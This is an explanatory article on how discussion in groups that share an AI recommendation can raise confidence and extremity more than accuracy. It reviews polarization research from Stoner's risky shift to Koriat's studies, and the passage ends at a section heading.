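# Confidence and polarization in groups that share an AI recommendation

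## What it means for a group to become more extreme or more confident

Group polarization is the tendency of a group's average view to become more extreme, after discussion, in the direction it already leaned. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, and related research has found that discussion also makes people more confident in their answers. Both findings are relevant to groups that share an AI recommendation, such as a hiring committee or medical team whose members have all seen the same AI output before they discuss a case. Experiments on such groups are few and mostly date from 2023 or later, so much of what can be said about them is inferred from older work on groups without AI. The terms used to describe these effects come from several fields, which do not agree on their meanings.

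### Three managers and a supplier

In a made-up example, three managers see an AI system's recommendation to drop a supplier. The firm will count the recommendation as right if the supplier misses deliveries within the year. Before they talk, the managers privately estimate the chance that it is right at 60%, 65% and 70%. After they talk, all three say 80%.

One supplier isn't enough to judge whether 80% confidence was too high. Suppose the managers work through a hundred recommendations like this one, agreeing with the AI on some and disagreeing on others. Their average confidence in the answers they choose rises from 65% before discussion to 80% after, and the share of their answers that are right rises from 62% to 64%.

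Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The managers began nearly calibrated, with 3 points of overconfidence, but ended with 16 because their confidence rose by 15 points while their accuracy rose by 2. This is confidence inflation, a rise in confidence larger than any rise in accuracy justifies. The effect on calibration also depends on where people start. If they say 60% and are right 75% of the time, gaining 15 points of confidence makes them better calibrated even if their accuracy stays the same.

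Researchers do not always use "calibration" to mean that confidence matches the share of correct answers. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had online workers predict, with an AI model's help, whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The workers rated their confidence from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("extremely confident"), and the researchers wanted high ratings on correct decisions and low ratings on wrong ones. This is useful but differs from matching confidence to accuracy. A manager who says 64% every time and is right 64% of the time is calibrated in the first sense, yet is no more confident when right than when wrong. It is also unknown what share of correct answers a rating of 4 out of 5 should match, so such a scale can show that groups are more confident than individuals, but not how overconfident either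 is.

### Polarization and choice shift

The managers polarized as well. Their average already leaned toward the recommendation at 65%, and it moved further that way, to 80%. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes the same movement on political questions. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more after talking to one another. In everyday use, polarization means a public splitting into hostile camps, but the managers moved closer together as they polarized, from a spread of ten points to none.

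Choice shift is the difference between a group's joint decision and the average of its members' judgments before discussion. If the managers' average was 65% and they enter a joint figure of 80%, the choice shift is 15 points. Polarization can be smaller. If the managers then privately wrote 70%, 75% and 80%, their average would have moved by only 10 points, and the joint figure would overstate what they had come to believe. Hinsz and Davis, in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found support for distinguishing the two, with polarization at the level of individuals and choice shift at the level of the group. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, instead use "choice shift" for any difference between the members' average attitude before and after interaction, with no joint decision involved.

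A yes-or-no decision can hide both effects. All three managers favoured dropping the supplier before and after they spoke, so an experimenter who recorded only "drop" or "keep" would see no change.

The average can also become more extreme without any member moving past the most extreme position someone already held. Suppose three people are on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), two of them at +2 and one at −1. Their average is 1. If the dissenter moves to +2, the average doubles, though the other two have not moved. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed a number of experiments and proposed that much of the reported movement happens this way, since it seemed to occur mainly in groups that started with a majority on one side and a minority on the other. They acknowledged that this is not the only source of movement. A minority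 joining the majority cannot explain the managers' shift, because they all began on the same side and finished above the highest of their private figures.

### When extremity and confidence are the same quantity

If an opinion is a probability that something is true, its extremity and the holder's confidence are both its distance from 50%. A manager whose estimate that a supplier will miss deliveries rises from 65% to 80% has become more extreme and more confident. The estimate can also be scored against whether the supplier misses deliveries.

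This holds for each person, but in a divided group the average probability and the average confidence can change by very different amounts. Suppose the three managers' private probabilities that the AI is right had been 30%, 60% and 75%. The average probability is 55%, but the manager at 30% is 70% confident that the AI is wrong, so average confidence is about 68%. If all three then settle on 70%, the average probability rises by 15 points and average confidence by less than 2. An experimenter who tracks only the average probability will report strong polarization, while one who tracks only average confidence will report almost no change.

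On attitude scales, extremity and confidence are separate. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale of support for gun control may be no surer of their view, while another person may be certain that the moderate position is correct. The same is true of risk scales. A researcher might ask for the lowest chance of success at which people would advise a friend to leave a secure job for a start-up. An answer of 3 in 10 is bolder than 5 in 10, but it is not more confident. No later event could prove either answer wrong, so confidence in them cannot be well or badly calibrated.

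Much of the classic evidence on polarization uses scales like these. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them run in West Germany, that include both risk acceptance and probability estimation. Results on risk acceptance show that discussion makes views more extreme, but they are weak evidence that it makes people overconfident about facts, which are usually what a group weighing an AI's prediction needs to judge.

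### How much confidence agreement justifies

A group that becomes more confident may have good reason to. For example, three judges might answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and find that they agree. The odds that one judge is right are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, the three judges' odds multiply to give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. The probability that their shared answer is right is therefore 3.375/4.375, or 77%.

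Counting gives the same answer. Over a thousand questions, the three judges are all right on 216 and all wrong on 64, so they agree on 280 and are right on 77% of those. Their agreement is extra evidence, even though no judge has become better at the task.

The 77% figure applies only when the judges reach agreement separately. On the other 720 questions they split two against one, and the majority is right on 432, or 60%, no better than a single judge. Over all 1,000 questions, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A group that always reached agreement through discussion, and so voiced 77% confidence on every question, would be about 12 points overconfident.

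The same rule applies when judges differ in confidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three students who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76% confident of innocence, and the other two are each 51% confident of guilt. A simple majority vote would find the suspect guilty. Multiplying the three students' odds of innocence instead gives about 3 to 1, or 75%, only slightly below the first student's 76% because the other two are nearly guessing. In practice the calculation adds the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent. It assumes that each member's confidence is accurate.

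Under this rule, the managers' odds of 1.5, 1.86 and 2.33 multiply to 6.5, a probability of 87%. By that standard, the 80% they settled on was cautious. But over a hundred such cases, they are right 64% of the time.

The managers' estimates are not independent. Each already reflects the AI recommendation, so multiplying the three counts it three times, a mistake with a long history in research on groups whose members share information. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who read the same X-ray. A poor image misleads all of them at once, and in the worst case their agreement carries no more information than a single reading. The move from 65% to 80% therefore does not by itself show that anything went wrong. It would be too small for three people with separate evidence, and it may be far too large for three people relying on one source. Only the record of right and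 wrong answers can show whether 80% is too low or too high.

Meyen and colleagues also built a task in which the rule should hold. Seven groups of three students watched rapid series of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each member saw a different series from the same coin and gave a private answer, with a percentage for confidence, before talking to the others. The groups chose correctly in 76.2% of trials, the same rate the rule achieved when applied to the private answers, and they stated less confidence than the rule allowed. The study had only 21 participants, but in it discussion did not raise confidence beyond what the evidence supported, and the members had separate evidence to share.

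### Reliance on the AI

Reliance is the share of cases in which the final decision agrees with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI recommendations that the final decision follows. Under-reliance is the share of correct AI recommendations that the final decision departs from. Chiang and colleagues compute all three this way. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which studies whether analysis written by a language model helps people decide, uses the same formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance.

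To put numbers on the managers, let the AI be right in 60 of their hundred cases and wrong in 40.

| | Before discussion (average manager) | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 36 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 14 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Reliance | 50% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 40% | 30% |
| Over-reliance | 35% | 45% |
| Correct answers | 62% | 64% |
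| Average confidence | 65% | 80% |

Discussion made participants more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. They gained six correct answers and lost four, for a net accuracy gain of two points.

Overall reliance is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations people follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI makes three recommendations, two of them correct, and people follow two of the three. People who followed both correct recommendations and overrode the wrong one would be 100% accurate, while people who followed the wrong one and only one of the correct ones would be 33.3% accurate.

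Researchers also disagree about what should count as over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the definition above, ten used a stricter one and two used another. Under the stricter definition, as stated in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person over-relies only if they first had the right answer, then received wrong advice and switched to the wrong answer. Someone who was already wrong and got the same answer from the AI does not count, because nobody can infer reliance when the first judgment matches the advice.

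The stricter definition is closer to what people usually mean by relying on something, but it requires a judgment made before the advice appeared, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected. It can't be applied to the managers, who gave their figures of 60%, 65% and 70% after seeing the recommendation, so nobody can tell how much the AI influenced them. The looser definition is easier to apply to a group whose members never recorded a first opinion, because it needs only the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer.

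### What a test needs

An experiment on whether a shared AI recommendation makes groups more extreme, or inflates their confidence, needs several things at once:

- Private judgments and confidence from every member before the discussion, on the same cases that the group will discuss. A further judgment from before the AI's recommendation appears would separate the AI's influence from the group's.
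- The same measures after the discussion, again in private, alongside any joint decision. Where the question has a right answer, percentages are much better than a five-point scale.
- Cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, with enough of each to analyse separately. If the AI is always right, a group that trusts it blindly looks wise.
- People who work alone with the same AI and get the same second look at each case. Second thoughts may shift confidence without any discussion.
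- Groups that discuss the same cases without AI. Working together can raise overconfidence on its own, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* reports. If groups without AI gained 12 points of confidence where the managers gained 15, the AI would account for at most three.

It is useful to include people who work alone without AI, because they show which mistakes would have happened anyway. For example, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counts following a wrong AI recommendation as over-reliance only where unassisted reviewers got the same requirement right.

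Experiments with AI-assisted groups tend to include only some of these elements. Chiang and colleagues compared groups of two or three people with individuals who had the same AI model, which was right on only 56.7% of the defendants in their pool. But they asked for confidence only after the final decision. Participants had made private predictions without AI some days earlier, but about other defendants, and no group worked without the model. The experiment can therefore compare groups with individuals at the end, but it cannot measure how far any group moved. Natali (2026) describes a design that partly addresses this problem by having members decide on their own before the group deliberates. One version puts the group first, and another puts the AI first.

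## 1961 to 1990: Discussion makes views more extreme, and two explanations compete

Before 1961, psychologists had reason to expect groups to moderate their members' opinions. In experiments from the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif asked people to say aloud how far a point of light had moved, and their estimates shifted toward the middle as they heard one another's. A committee might likewise average out the views of its boldest and most timid members. But committees differ in a way that turned out to matter. As Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* explains, they also discuss the question and try to agree on an answer, which Sherif's participants did not.

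### The risky shift

Many people in business believed that groups were more cautious than individuals. Stoner (1961) tested this belief in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The test used a set of stories now known as choice dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer has a modestly paid job for life, and a small new company with an uncertain future offers him better pay and a share of the business. Participants ticked the lowest chance of the company's survival at which they would advise him to move, from 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, or advised him to stay whatever the odds. A lower number means accepting more risk. Participants answered a dozen such stories alone, then discussed each one in small groups and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average.

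Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, used twelve everyday situations of the same type to test whether groups would become more cautious, become bolder or average their members' views. The groups became bolder. Members also gave bolder answers when they responded alone afterwards, even two to six weeks later, so discussion had changed their own views as well as the group's decisions. The researchers suggested that members of a group share responsibility for a bad outcome, so each feels freer to take risks.

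The shifts were small. In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift* (1971), Myers, Wong and Murdoch gave students three dilemmas on which people tend to favour risk. In one condition, a discussion of up to three minutes lowered the minimum odds of success they would accept from an average of 3.31 in 10 to 2.71 in 10, or from about one in three to slightly better than one in four.

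### From risk to polarization

Some dilemmas moved groups toward caution. In one, Roger, a young father with a secure but badly paid job, is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy a stock that may triple in value or collapse. People advise caution before discussing his case, and more caution afterwards. Shared responsibility does not explain this, since it should make people bolder about Roger's stock too. Stoner's doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts*, linked the direction of the shift to whether people's values generally favour risk or caution in that situation.

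*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* later pooled 126 effects from 33 articles and found an overall tendency toward risk. This average is hard to interpret because it depends on which dilemmas researchers chose. If people initially lean toward risk on most of them, groups that move further in the direction they already lean would also show an overall tendency toward risk.

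Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed that the effect had little to do with risk as such. They had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, then their president, and, in a separate experiment, Americans. After discussion, the students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their mildly unfavourable view of Americans became more unfavourable. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this polarization.

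Myers and Bishop (1970) then sorted high school students into groups with relatively high or low racial prejudice and had them discuss issues such as property rights and open housing. On a scale from −9 to +9, the less prejudiced groups moved from 2.94 to 3.41, while the more prejudiced groups moved the opposite way, to −3.01. Both kinds of group had polarized in the sense used here, which left them further apart.

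Lamm and colleagues collected before-and-after averages from these and similar experiments, including two by British researchers: Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) on dilemmas, and Gouge and Fraser (1972) on social issues. The last column below shows how far the average moved, divided by the length of the scale.

| Experiment | Topic | Scale | Before | After | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni | De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
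| Moscovici and Zavalloni | Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Myers and Bishop | Race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig | Dilemmas that favour risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig | Dilemmas that favour caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |
| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people agree with | 1 to 11 | 3.26 | 2.47 | 8% |
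| Gouge and Fraser | Statements most people disagree with | 1 to 11 | 7.33 | 7.56 | 2% |

The average opinion always moved away from the midpoint, but it never went from mild to fanatical. The shift on cautious dilemmas was also too small for Fraser and colleagues to count as reliable.

The experiments also address two other explanations. Answering the same question twice does not explain the shift, since control participants who did so without discussion showed none. The shift is also not just an extreme compromise that nobody believes in. Myers and Bishop did not ask their groups to agree on anything, and several of the other teams measured private opinions again after the consensus and found that the shift remained.

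### The persuasive-arguments account

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that groups polarize because their members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. On this account, every question has a pool of arguments, some on each side, that people in a given culture could think of. Each person knows only some of them and leans toward the side those arguments better support. If most of the good arguments in the pool favour one side, most people will lean that way, but for somewhat different reasons. When they talk, they hear one another's reasons and lean further.

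An argument's effect depends on how valid it seems and how new it is to the listener. A sound argument that the listener already knows has no effect, because the listener's opinion already reflects it. A new argument that the listener thinks is nonsense also has no effect.

Suppose the three managers deciding whether to drop a supplier have no AI recommendation. There are six good reasons to drop the supplier and three to keep it, all equally strong. Each manager knows two reasons to drop it and one to keep it, and no two managers know the same reason, so each leans toward dropping it by one reason. If they tell each other everything, each knows all nine reasons and leans toward dropping it by three. They have polarized by learning new reasons, without showing bias or giving in to pressure.

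If all three managers know the same two reasons to drop the supplier and the same reason to keep it, discussion gives them no new reasons, and they still lean towards dropping it by one. If they know different reasons, but one manager's two reasons for dropping the supplier are rumours that a colleague can disprove, four good reasons remain for dropping it and three for keeping it, so the lean is again one.

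Most real arguments fall between these cases, because some members know them and others do not. If each of three people has an independent probability *q* of knowing an argument, any one of them will learn it from the discussion when two things happen: that person does not know it, and at least one of the others does. The probability of both is

(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)²).

If 10% of people know an argument, each group member has a 17% chance of learning it from the discussion. The chance rises to 38% if 40% of people know the argument, falls to 10% if 90% know it, and is zero if everybody does. On this account, discussion teaches people the most when a good argument is neither rare nor common. The calculation assumes that people mention everything they know, which they often don't do in groups.

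### The social-comparison account

The main alternative is that people polarize because they learn where others stand. Many people like to see themselves as a little ahead of the average in whatever their group admires. Someone who admires boldness, for example, will think of themselves as bolder than most. But if everyone thinks this, most of them will find out in discussion that they are only typical, and some will take bolder positions to regain their lead or at least keep up.

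People do misjudge their peers in this way. Before any discussion, the students Myers and colleagues studied gave answers of around 3.4 in 10 to the risk-leaning dilemmas and guessed that their fellow students would answer between 4.3 and 4.7. So they thought they were bolder than average. On the caution-leaning dilemmas, they mostly thought they were more careful than average, though the difference was smaller.

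In Sanders and Baron's (1977) version of this account, people shift because they want to compare well with others, and arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur argued in their reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that several of their studies show that arguments alone are an adequate explanation.

### Experiments that separate arguments from positions

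In an ordinary discussion, people hear arguments and learn positions at the same time, so researchers tried to provide one without the other. *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* (Wallach and Kogan, 1964) separated learning which risks others favour, discussing the question and reaching a consensus. Discussion increased risk taking whether or not the group had to agree. When members exchanged positions and reached a consensus without discussion, they settled near the middle of their positions and risk taking did not increase.

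The experiment by Myers and colleagues made the separation sharper. They gave 138 students six dilemmas, three leaning toward risk and three toward caution, and divided them into thirty small groups under three conditions:

- Positions only. Each person in the circle read out a number, such as "3 in 10", and then everybody answered again.
- Arguments only. The group discussed each dilemma for up to three minutes, with instructions not to reveal the number they had chosen.
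- Both. The group read out their numbers and then discussed.

If only comparison matters, hearing arguments without learning others' positions should produce no shift. If only arguments matter, learning others' positions without hearing arguments should produce no shift. If both matter, the shift should be largest when people get both.

None of these happened. All three conditions produced a significant shift in the direction the dilemma already favoured. Summed over the two kinds of dilemma, the shift was 0.33 scale points for positions only, 0.96 for arguments only and 0.53 for both. The differences between conditions were not significant, but with ten groups in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It shows that positions alone can move people, but it is weak evidence about whether arguments move them more.

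The researchers also checked whether people in the arguments-only condition had guessed each other's numbers anyway. Their guesses were off by 2.11 points on average. Guesses about people in other groups were off by 2.39, so the discussion had revealed a little about members' numbers. People who had heard the numbers were off by only 0.84.

Even so, the arguments-only groups' estimate of the average student's answer on the risk-leaning dilemmas moved from 4.30 to 3.32, almost the same as the average of their own first answers. Other researchers who had found the same thing took it as support for social comparison, because people who hear arguments for risk may infer that their peers like risk. Myers and colleagues pointed out that the new estimate could equally be a result of the shift, because someone who has just been persuaded that a gamble is sensible may assume that others agree.

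Social comparison did worse on another test. If people move because they discover that they are not ahead of others, those who thought they were furthest ahead should move the most. But after allowing for how risky each person's first answer was, the researchers found almost no relationship between the size of the imagined lead and the size of the shift (correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.12).

Burnstein and Vinokur (1975) proposed an explanation for why learning other people's positions can shift a person's own, even without hearing their arguments. In their experiment, learning others' choices moved participants only if they then had time to think about the same question. Those who had to think about something else did not shift. On this view, a person who learns that three colleagues would accept long odds may wonder why and think of reasons that had not occurred to them before. This is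 a clever defence of the persuasive-arguments account, but it also makes the account much harder to refute, because any effect of positions can now be attributed to arguments that nobody voiced.

A better test came from divided groups. Suppose two people who favor a proposal discuss it with two who oppose it. If people compare themselves with those on their own side, each pair should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If people respond to arguments, each pair should hear good reasons for the opposite view that it had not considered, and the gap should shrink. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in groups of this kind. The gap shrank a great deal, while the groups' averages became somewhat more extreme, a much smaller change.

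This favours the persuasive-arguments account. Discussion makes people more extreme when they already agree on which side is right, but mostly brings them together when they are evenly split.

### Isenberg's meta-analysis

By the mid-1980s there were enough experiments to compare the two explanations statistically. Isenberg (1986) pooled published tests of each and expressed the results as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect relationship. The average was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. Squaring these shows that persuasive arguments explained roughly 56% of the variation in the experiments that tested them, and social comparison explained roughly 19% in its own.

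Isenberg concluded that both processes operate, often together, and that arguments usually have the larger effect. The 0.75 and 0.44 figures don't show how much each process contributes in an ordinary meeting, because they come mostly from different experiments. Giving people a dozen strong arguments is a stronger treatment than showing them a list of numbers, which could partly explain the gap between the two figures.

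Arguments seem to have more influence when the question has a right answer, when members want to get it right and when they answer in private. Other people's positions seem to have more influence on matters of taste or value, in groups that want harmony and when everyone answers in public. Much of this research used choice dilemmas, which have no right answer, so social comparison probably had more influence than it would in a team that reads X-rays.

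### Conforming to what the group stands for

John Turner and his colleagues proposed a third account, self-categorization. In their account, people who think of themselves as members of a group form an idea of what a typical member believes and move toward it. Polarization happens because the most typical position, the one that best combines closeness to fellow members with distance from outsiders, can differ from the group's average.

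Turner's group made this precise by dividing a member's average distance from outsiders by their average distance from fellow members. The member with the highest ratio is the most typical. Suppose three managers rate their support for dropping a supplier at 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, while everyone in a rival department rates it at 4. The manager at 7 is 3 points from the rivals and on average 2 from her colleagues, a ratio of 1.5. The manager at 9 is 5 points from the rivals and on average 3 from his colleagues, a ratio of 1.67. So 9 is the most typical position, and a group that conforms to it will move up from its average of 7.

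If a second rival department of the same size rates its support at 10, the average distance between the manager at 9 and the outsiders falls to 3, and his ratio falls to 1. The manager at 7 keeps her ratio of 1.5, so the group should now settle on its average.

Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) tested this idea with choice dilemmas. They expected a group to become more cautious when it compared itself with a riskier group, riskier when it compared itself with a more cautious one, and to stay where it was when it compared itself with both. Their results supported the idea, as participants converged on a riskier norm for risky items and a more cautious norm for cautious ones. Neither of the older accounts gives outside groups this role, so if the comparison group affects the shift, that is evidence that something besides arguments and ordinary comparison is involved.

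### Majority rule without any change of mind

A group can make more extreme decisions than its members would individually, even if nobody changes their mind. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* calls this direct effect of the decision procedure aggregation, and distinguishes it from the effect of communication. Davis (1973) developed a general method for studying aggregation, which he called social decision schemes. A scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group decision for every way the members might divide at the start. In the simplest scheme, the majority wins.

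Suppose three people each favour an option with probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that all three favour it is *p*³. The probability that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any one of the three could be the dissenter. A majority therefore chooses the option with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Subtracting *p* from this leaves *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is between one half and 1 and negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. So a majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If each person has a 70% chance of favouring an option, the group will choose it 78% of the time, and if the chance is 30%, the group will choose it 22% of the time. The gain is largest, at nearly 10 percentage points, when *p* is about 79%. It is bigger in bigger groups. Five people with a 70% chance each will choose the option 84% of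 the time.

Voting can also produce a shift on a scale. If three people would accept odds of 3, 3 and 9 in 10 on a choice dilemma, their average is 5, but a majority vote gives 3. An experimenter who compares the group's answer with its members' average will record a shift of two points toward risk, even though no one has changed their mind.

This explains some choice shifts, perhaps many of those in the early studies that compared individual answers with a group consensus. It cannot explain why people's private opinions are more extreme after discussion, or why groups shift when they have nothing to vote on.

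### What each account predicts for a shared AI recommendation

None of these experiments involved an AI, so the predictions that follow are inferences from the accounts and not findings.

When an AI recommendation comes with reasons that every member reads before the meeting, those reasons may well persuade people, but they do so when people read them. No one can learn them from a colleague during the discussion. The persuasive-arguments account therefore predicts little polarization from a discussion in which members only repeat the AI's reasons to each other.

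Groups should polarize more if members bring their own reasons. For example, someone convinced by the recommendation may mention a late delivery last spring that the AI had no record of. Groups should also polarize more if members consult an AI separately and get answers that point the same way but give different reasons. The managers would then be like the three who each knew two reasons that the others did not. Separate conversations with the same AI model may produce much the same reasons, though, which would leave members less to learn from each other.

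Under the persuasive-arguments account, a group can also move away from the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI gives three managers the same three reasons to drop a supplier, and each manager knows a different reason to keep it that the AI didn't mention. Before the meeting, each has three reasons to drop the supplier and one to keep it, so all three agree with the AI. If they share what they know, each has three reasons on each side and becomes undecided. Whether real groups would do this depends on whether members mention what only they know.

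In a later experiment, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated and used one another's arguments. If the same is true of AI advice, a team that spends half an hour restating the AI's reasons could become more extreme without learning anything.

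Social comparison, by contrast, predicts that members will become more confident in the AI's recommendation when they learn that others endorse it more strongly than they had assumed, even if nobody gives a reason. A manager who privately thinks the AI is 65% likely to be right, and assumes her colleagues would say 55%, should become more confident when she learns that they also say 65%. If she had already guessed their views correctly, comparison should not change her confidence. Seeing others agree may also make her more confident for reasons unrelated to comparison, a question studied in a separate line of research.

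The direction of the shift would depend on what the group admires. In an office that values using the latest tools, people who learn that their colleagues trust the AI should want to trust it at least as much. In a profession that values independent judgment, learning that colleagues trust the AI might have little effect, and learning that they are sceptical might make everyone more sceptical. The effect should be stronger when members state their opinions of the AI in front of each other than when they record them in private.

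In the self-categorization account, the direction of the shift also depends on whom the group sees as outsiders. A team that defines itself against colleagues who refuse to use AI should move toward the recommendation, but a team that sees the AI itself as the outsider could move away from it, since a position far from the AI's would then best distinguish the group. This is the most speculative of the predictions, because the account came out of research on groups of people, and researchers then had no reason to ask whether a machine could be an out-group.

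Under majority rule, the probability that each member follows the AI after seeing its recommendation predicts how often the group will follow it. In the managers' imaginary record, the average manager followed the AI before discussion in 60% of the cases where it was right and 35% of the cases where it was wrong. If each manager had those same chances in every case, independently of the others, a majority vote would follow the AI in 65% of the cases where it was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong. Voting would therefore have reduced over-reliance, but in the example over-reliance rose to 45%.

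But some wrong recommendations are more convincing than others. Suppose that in half of the cases where the AI is wrong, its mistake is plausible and each manager has a 70% chance of following it, while in the other half the mistake is obvious and nobody follows it. The average manager still follows the AI 35% of the time when it is wrong, but a majority now does so 39% of the time. A plausible mistake shown to all three managers can therefore increase the group's over-reliance even if they don't persuade each other.

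At the other extreme, if three managers all respond to a recommendation the same way, voting neither helps nor hurts, because they already agree. Researchers who have the members' private answers can work out what a vote would have produced in each case. Only a shift beyond that result is evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind.

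## 1989 to 2021: Discussion raises confidence more than accuracy

Choice dilemmas have no right answer, so the early polarization experiments could not show whether a group's shift brought it closer to the truth. Sniezek and Henry (1989), in *Accuracy and Confidence in Group Judgment*, used questions with known answers and also measured how sure people were. They asked people, working alone and in groups of three, to estimate how often each of fifteen causes of death occurs in the United States and to give a range that they were 99% sure contained the true figure. The groups were more accurate than individuals and gave narrower ranges, which Sniezek and Henry took to mean that the groups were more confident.

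Whether the groups' extra confidence was justified depends on how often the true figure fell inside their narrower ranges. Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall, in *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, point out that nobody calculated calibration in this experiment. Calibration was also not calculated in an experiment by Stephenson and Wagner (1989), in which pairs recalled a witnessed event more accurately and more confidently than individuals did. Allwood and Björhag (1990) did measure it, and found that pairs were more confident than individuals on general knowledge questions and no more accurate, but did not differ detectably from them in calibration.

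### Building a case for a view

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, ran three studies to test the common assumption that people consult others to learn something. Participants talked with other people and then made a final decision alone, so the results reflect their private beliefs rather than a position the group had agreed on.

In two of the studies, people predicted sports results. Discussion made them more confident, but it did not improve their accuracy, calibration, or resolution, which is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong.

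Heath and Gonzalez then asked whether people were gathering information in these conversations. If they were, they should have responded to what they heard. Suppose one of the three managers is 65% sure that the AI is right about the supplier, and her two colleagues, who are as reliable as she is and reached their views separately, are each 65% sure that it is wrong. Multiplying the odds gives a 35% chance that the AI is right, so she should change sides. If she doesn't trust her colleagues that much, she should at least become less sure. With dilemmas of the kind Stoner used, Heath and Gonzalez found little such adjustment. Even people whose partners unanimously disagreed with them often kept both their choice and their confidence. The Association for Psychological Science reports that pairs were similarly stubborn and would have been more accurate if they had yielded to outside input.

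Their alternative explanation is rationale construction. To discuss a choice, people have to explain it, and explaining it makes them surer of it, whatever the other person says. The third study tested this by having participants build a case for their position on their own, and their confidence still rose.

That is good evidence that building a case is enough to raise confidence, but weaker evidence that this is what happens in a conversation, where people also hear arguments and learn who agrees with them. Heath and Gonzalez called the test preliminary. Sports predictions may also be an unusually hard setting in which to show that people learn from one another, because fans who follow the same news have little to tell each other, whereas a purchasing manager and a warehouse manager may know quite different things about a supplier.

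According to the persuasive-arguments account, people move because they learn new arguments, but Heath and Gonzalez's participants seemed to learn very little. Heath and Gonzalez also doubted that "shift" and "polarization" were the right labels for the older results, since their most consistent finding was that people became more confident in their decisions. Their explanation implies that a person who writes a justification for an AI's recommendation alone should also become surer of it, though nobody in this literature tested this. Some of the inflated confidence in an AI-assisted team could therefore arise before anyone meets.

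### Hearing that others agree

Baron and colleagues (1996) found that hearing others agree with an opinion also makes people more confident in it and makes the opinion more extreme. People who are unsure have a reason to stay near the middle of a scale, where they can't be badly wrong. Once agreement removes their doubt, they can state their opinion at full strength. On this view, a like-minded group can polarize even if nobody offers a new argument or tries to outdo the others.

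In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat measured how much agreement adds to confidence and whether the increase is justified. Forty pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Koriat chose eight comparisons that most people had judged correctly in an earlier experiment and eight that most had judged wrongly. Each student answered alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The pair then discussed the question and agreed on an answer, and each member rated their confidence in it.

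In two thirds of the trials, both students had already chosen the same line. These pairs talked for 5.8 seconds on average, and their confidence rose from 75% to 83%. Six seconds leaves little time to build a case, so the rise looks more like the effect Baron and colleagues described than like rationale construction. Pairs who had chosen different lines talked for 73 seconds, and their average confidence still rose, from 72% to 76%. Students whose choice the pair did not adopt were, on average, 72% sure of the answer they had rejected about a minute earlier.

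When two students agreed, their confidence rose by eight points, from 75% to 83%, but their agreement made them only four or five points more likely to be right, assuming they answered independently. Alone, students were right on 82% of the ordinary items and 33% of the misleading ones. At those rates, two students will both be right on 67% of the ordinary items and both wrong on 3%. On the misleading items, they will both be right 11% of the time and both wrong 44% of the time. Across the whole set, a pair that agrees is therefore right about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for one student. The students were not calibrated. If they had been, a rise to 83% would have been too small, because two independent, calibrated people who are each 75% sure should be 90% sure once they agree.

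### Discussion strengthens the popular answer

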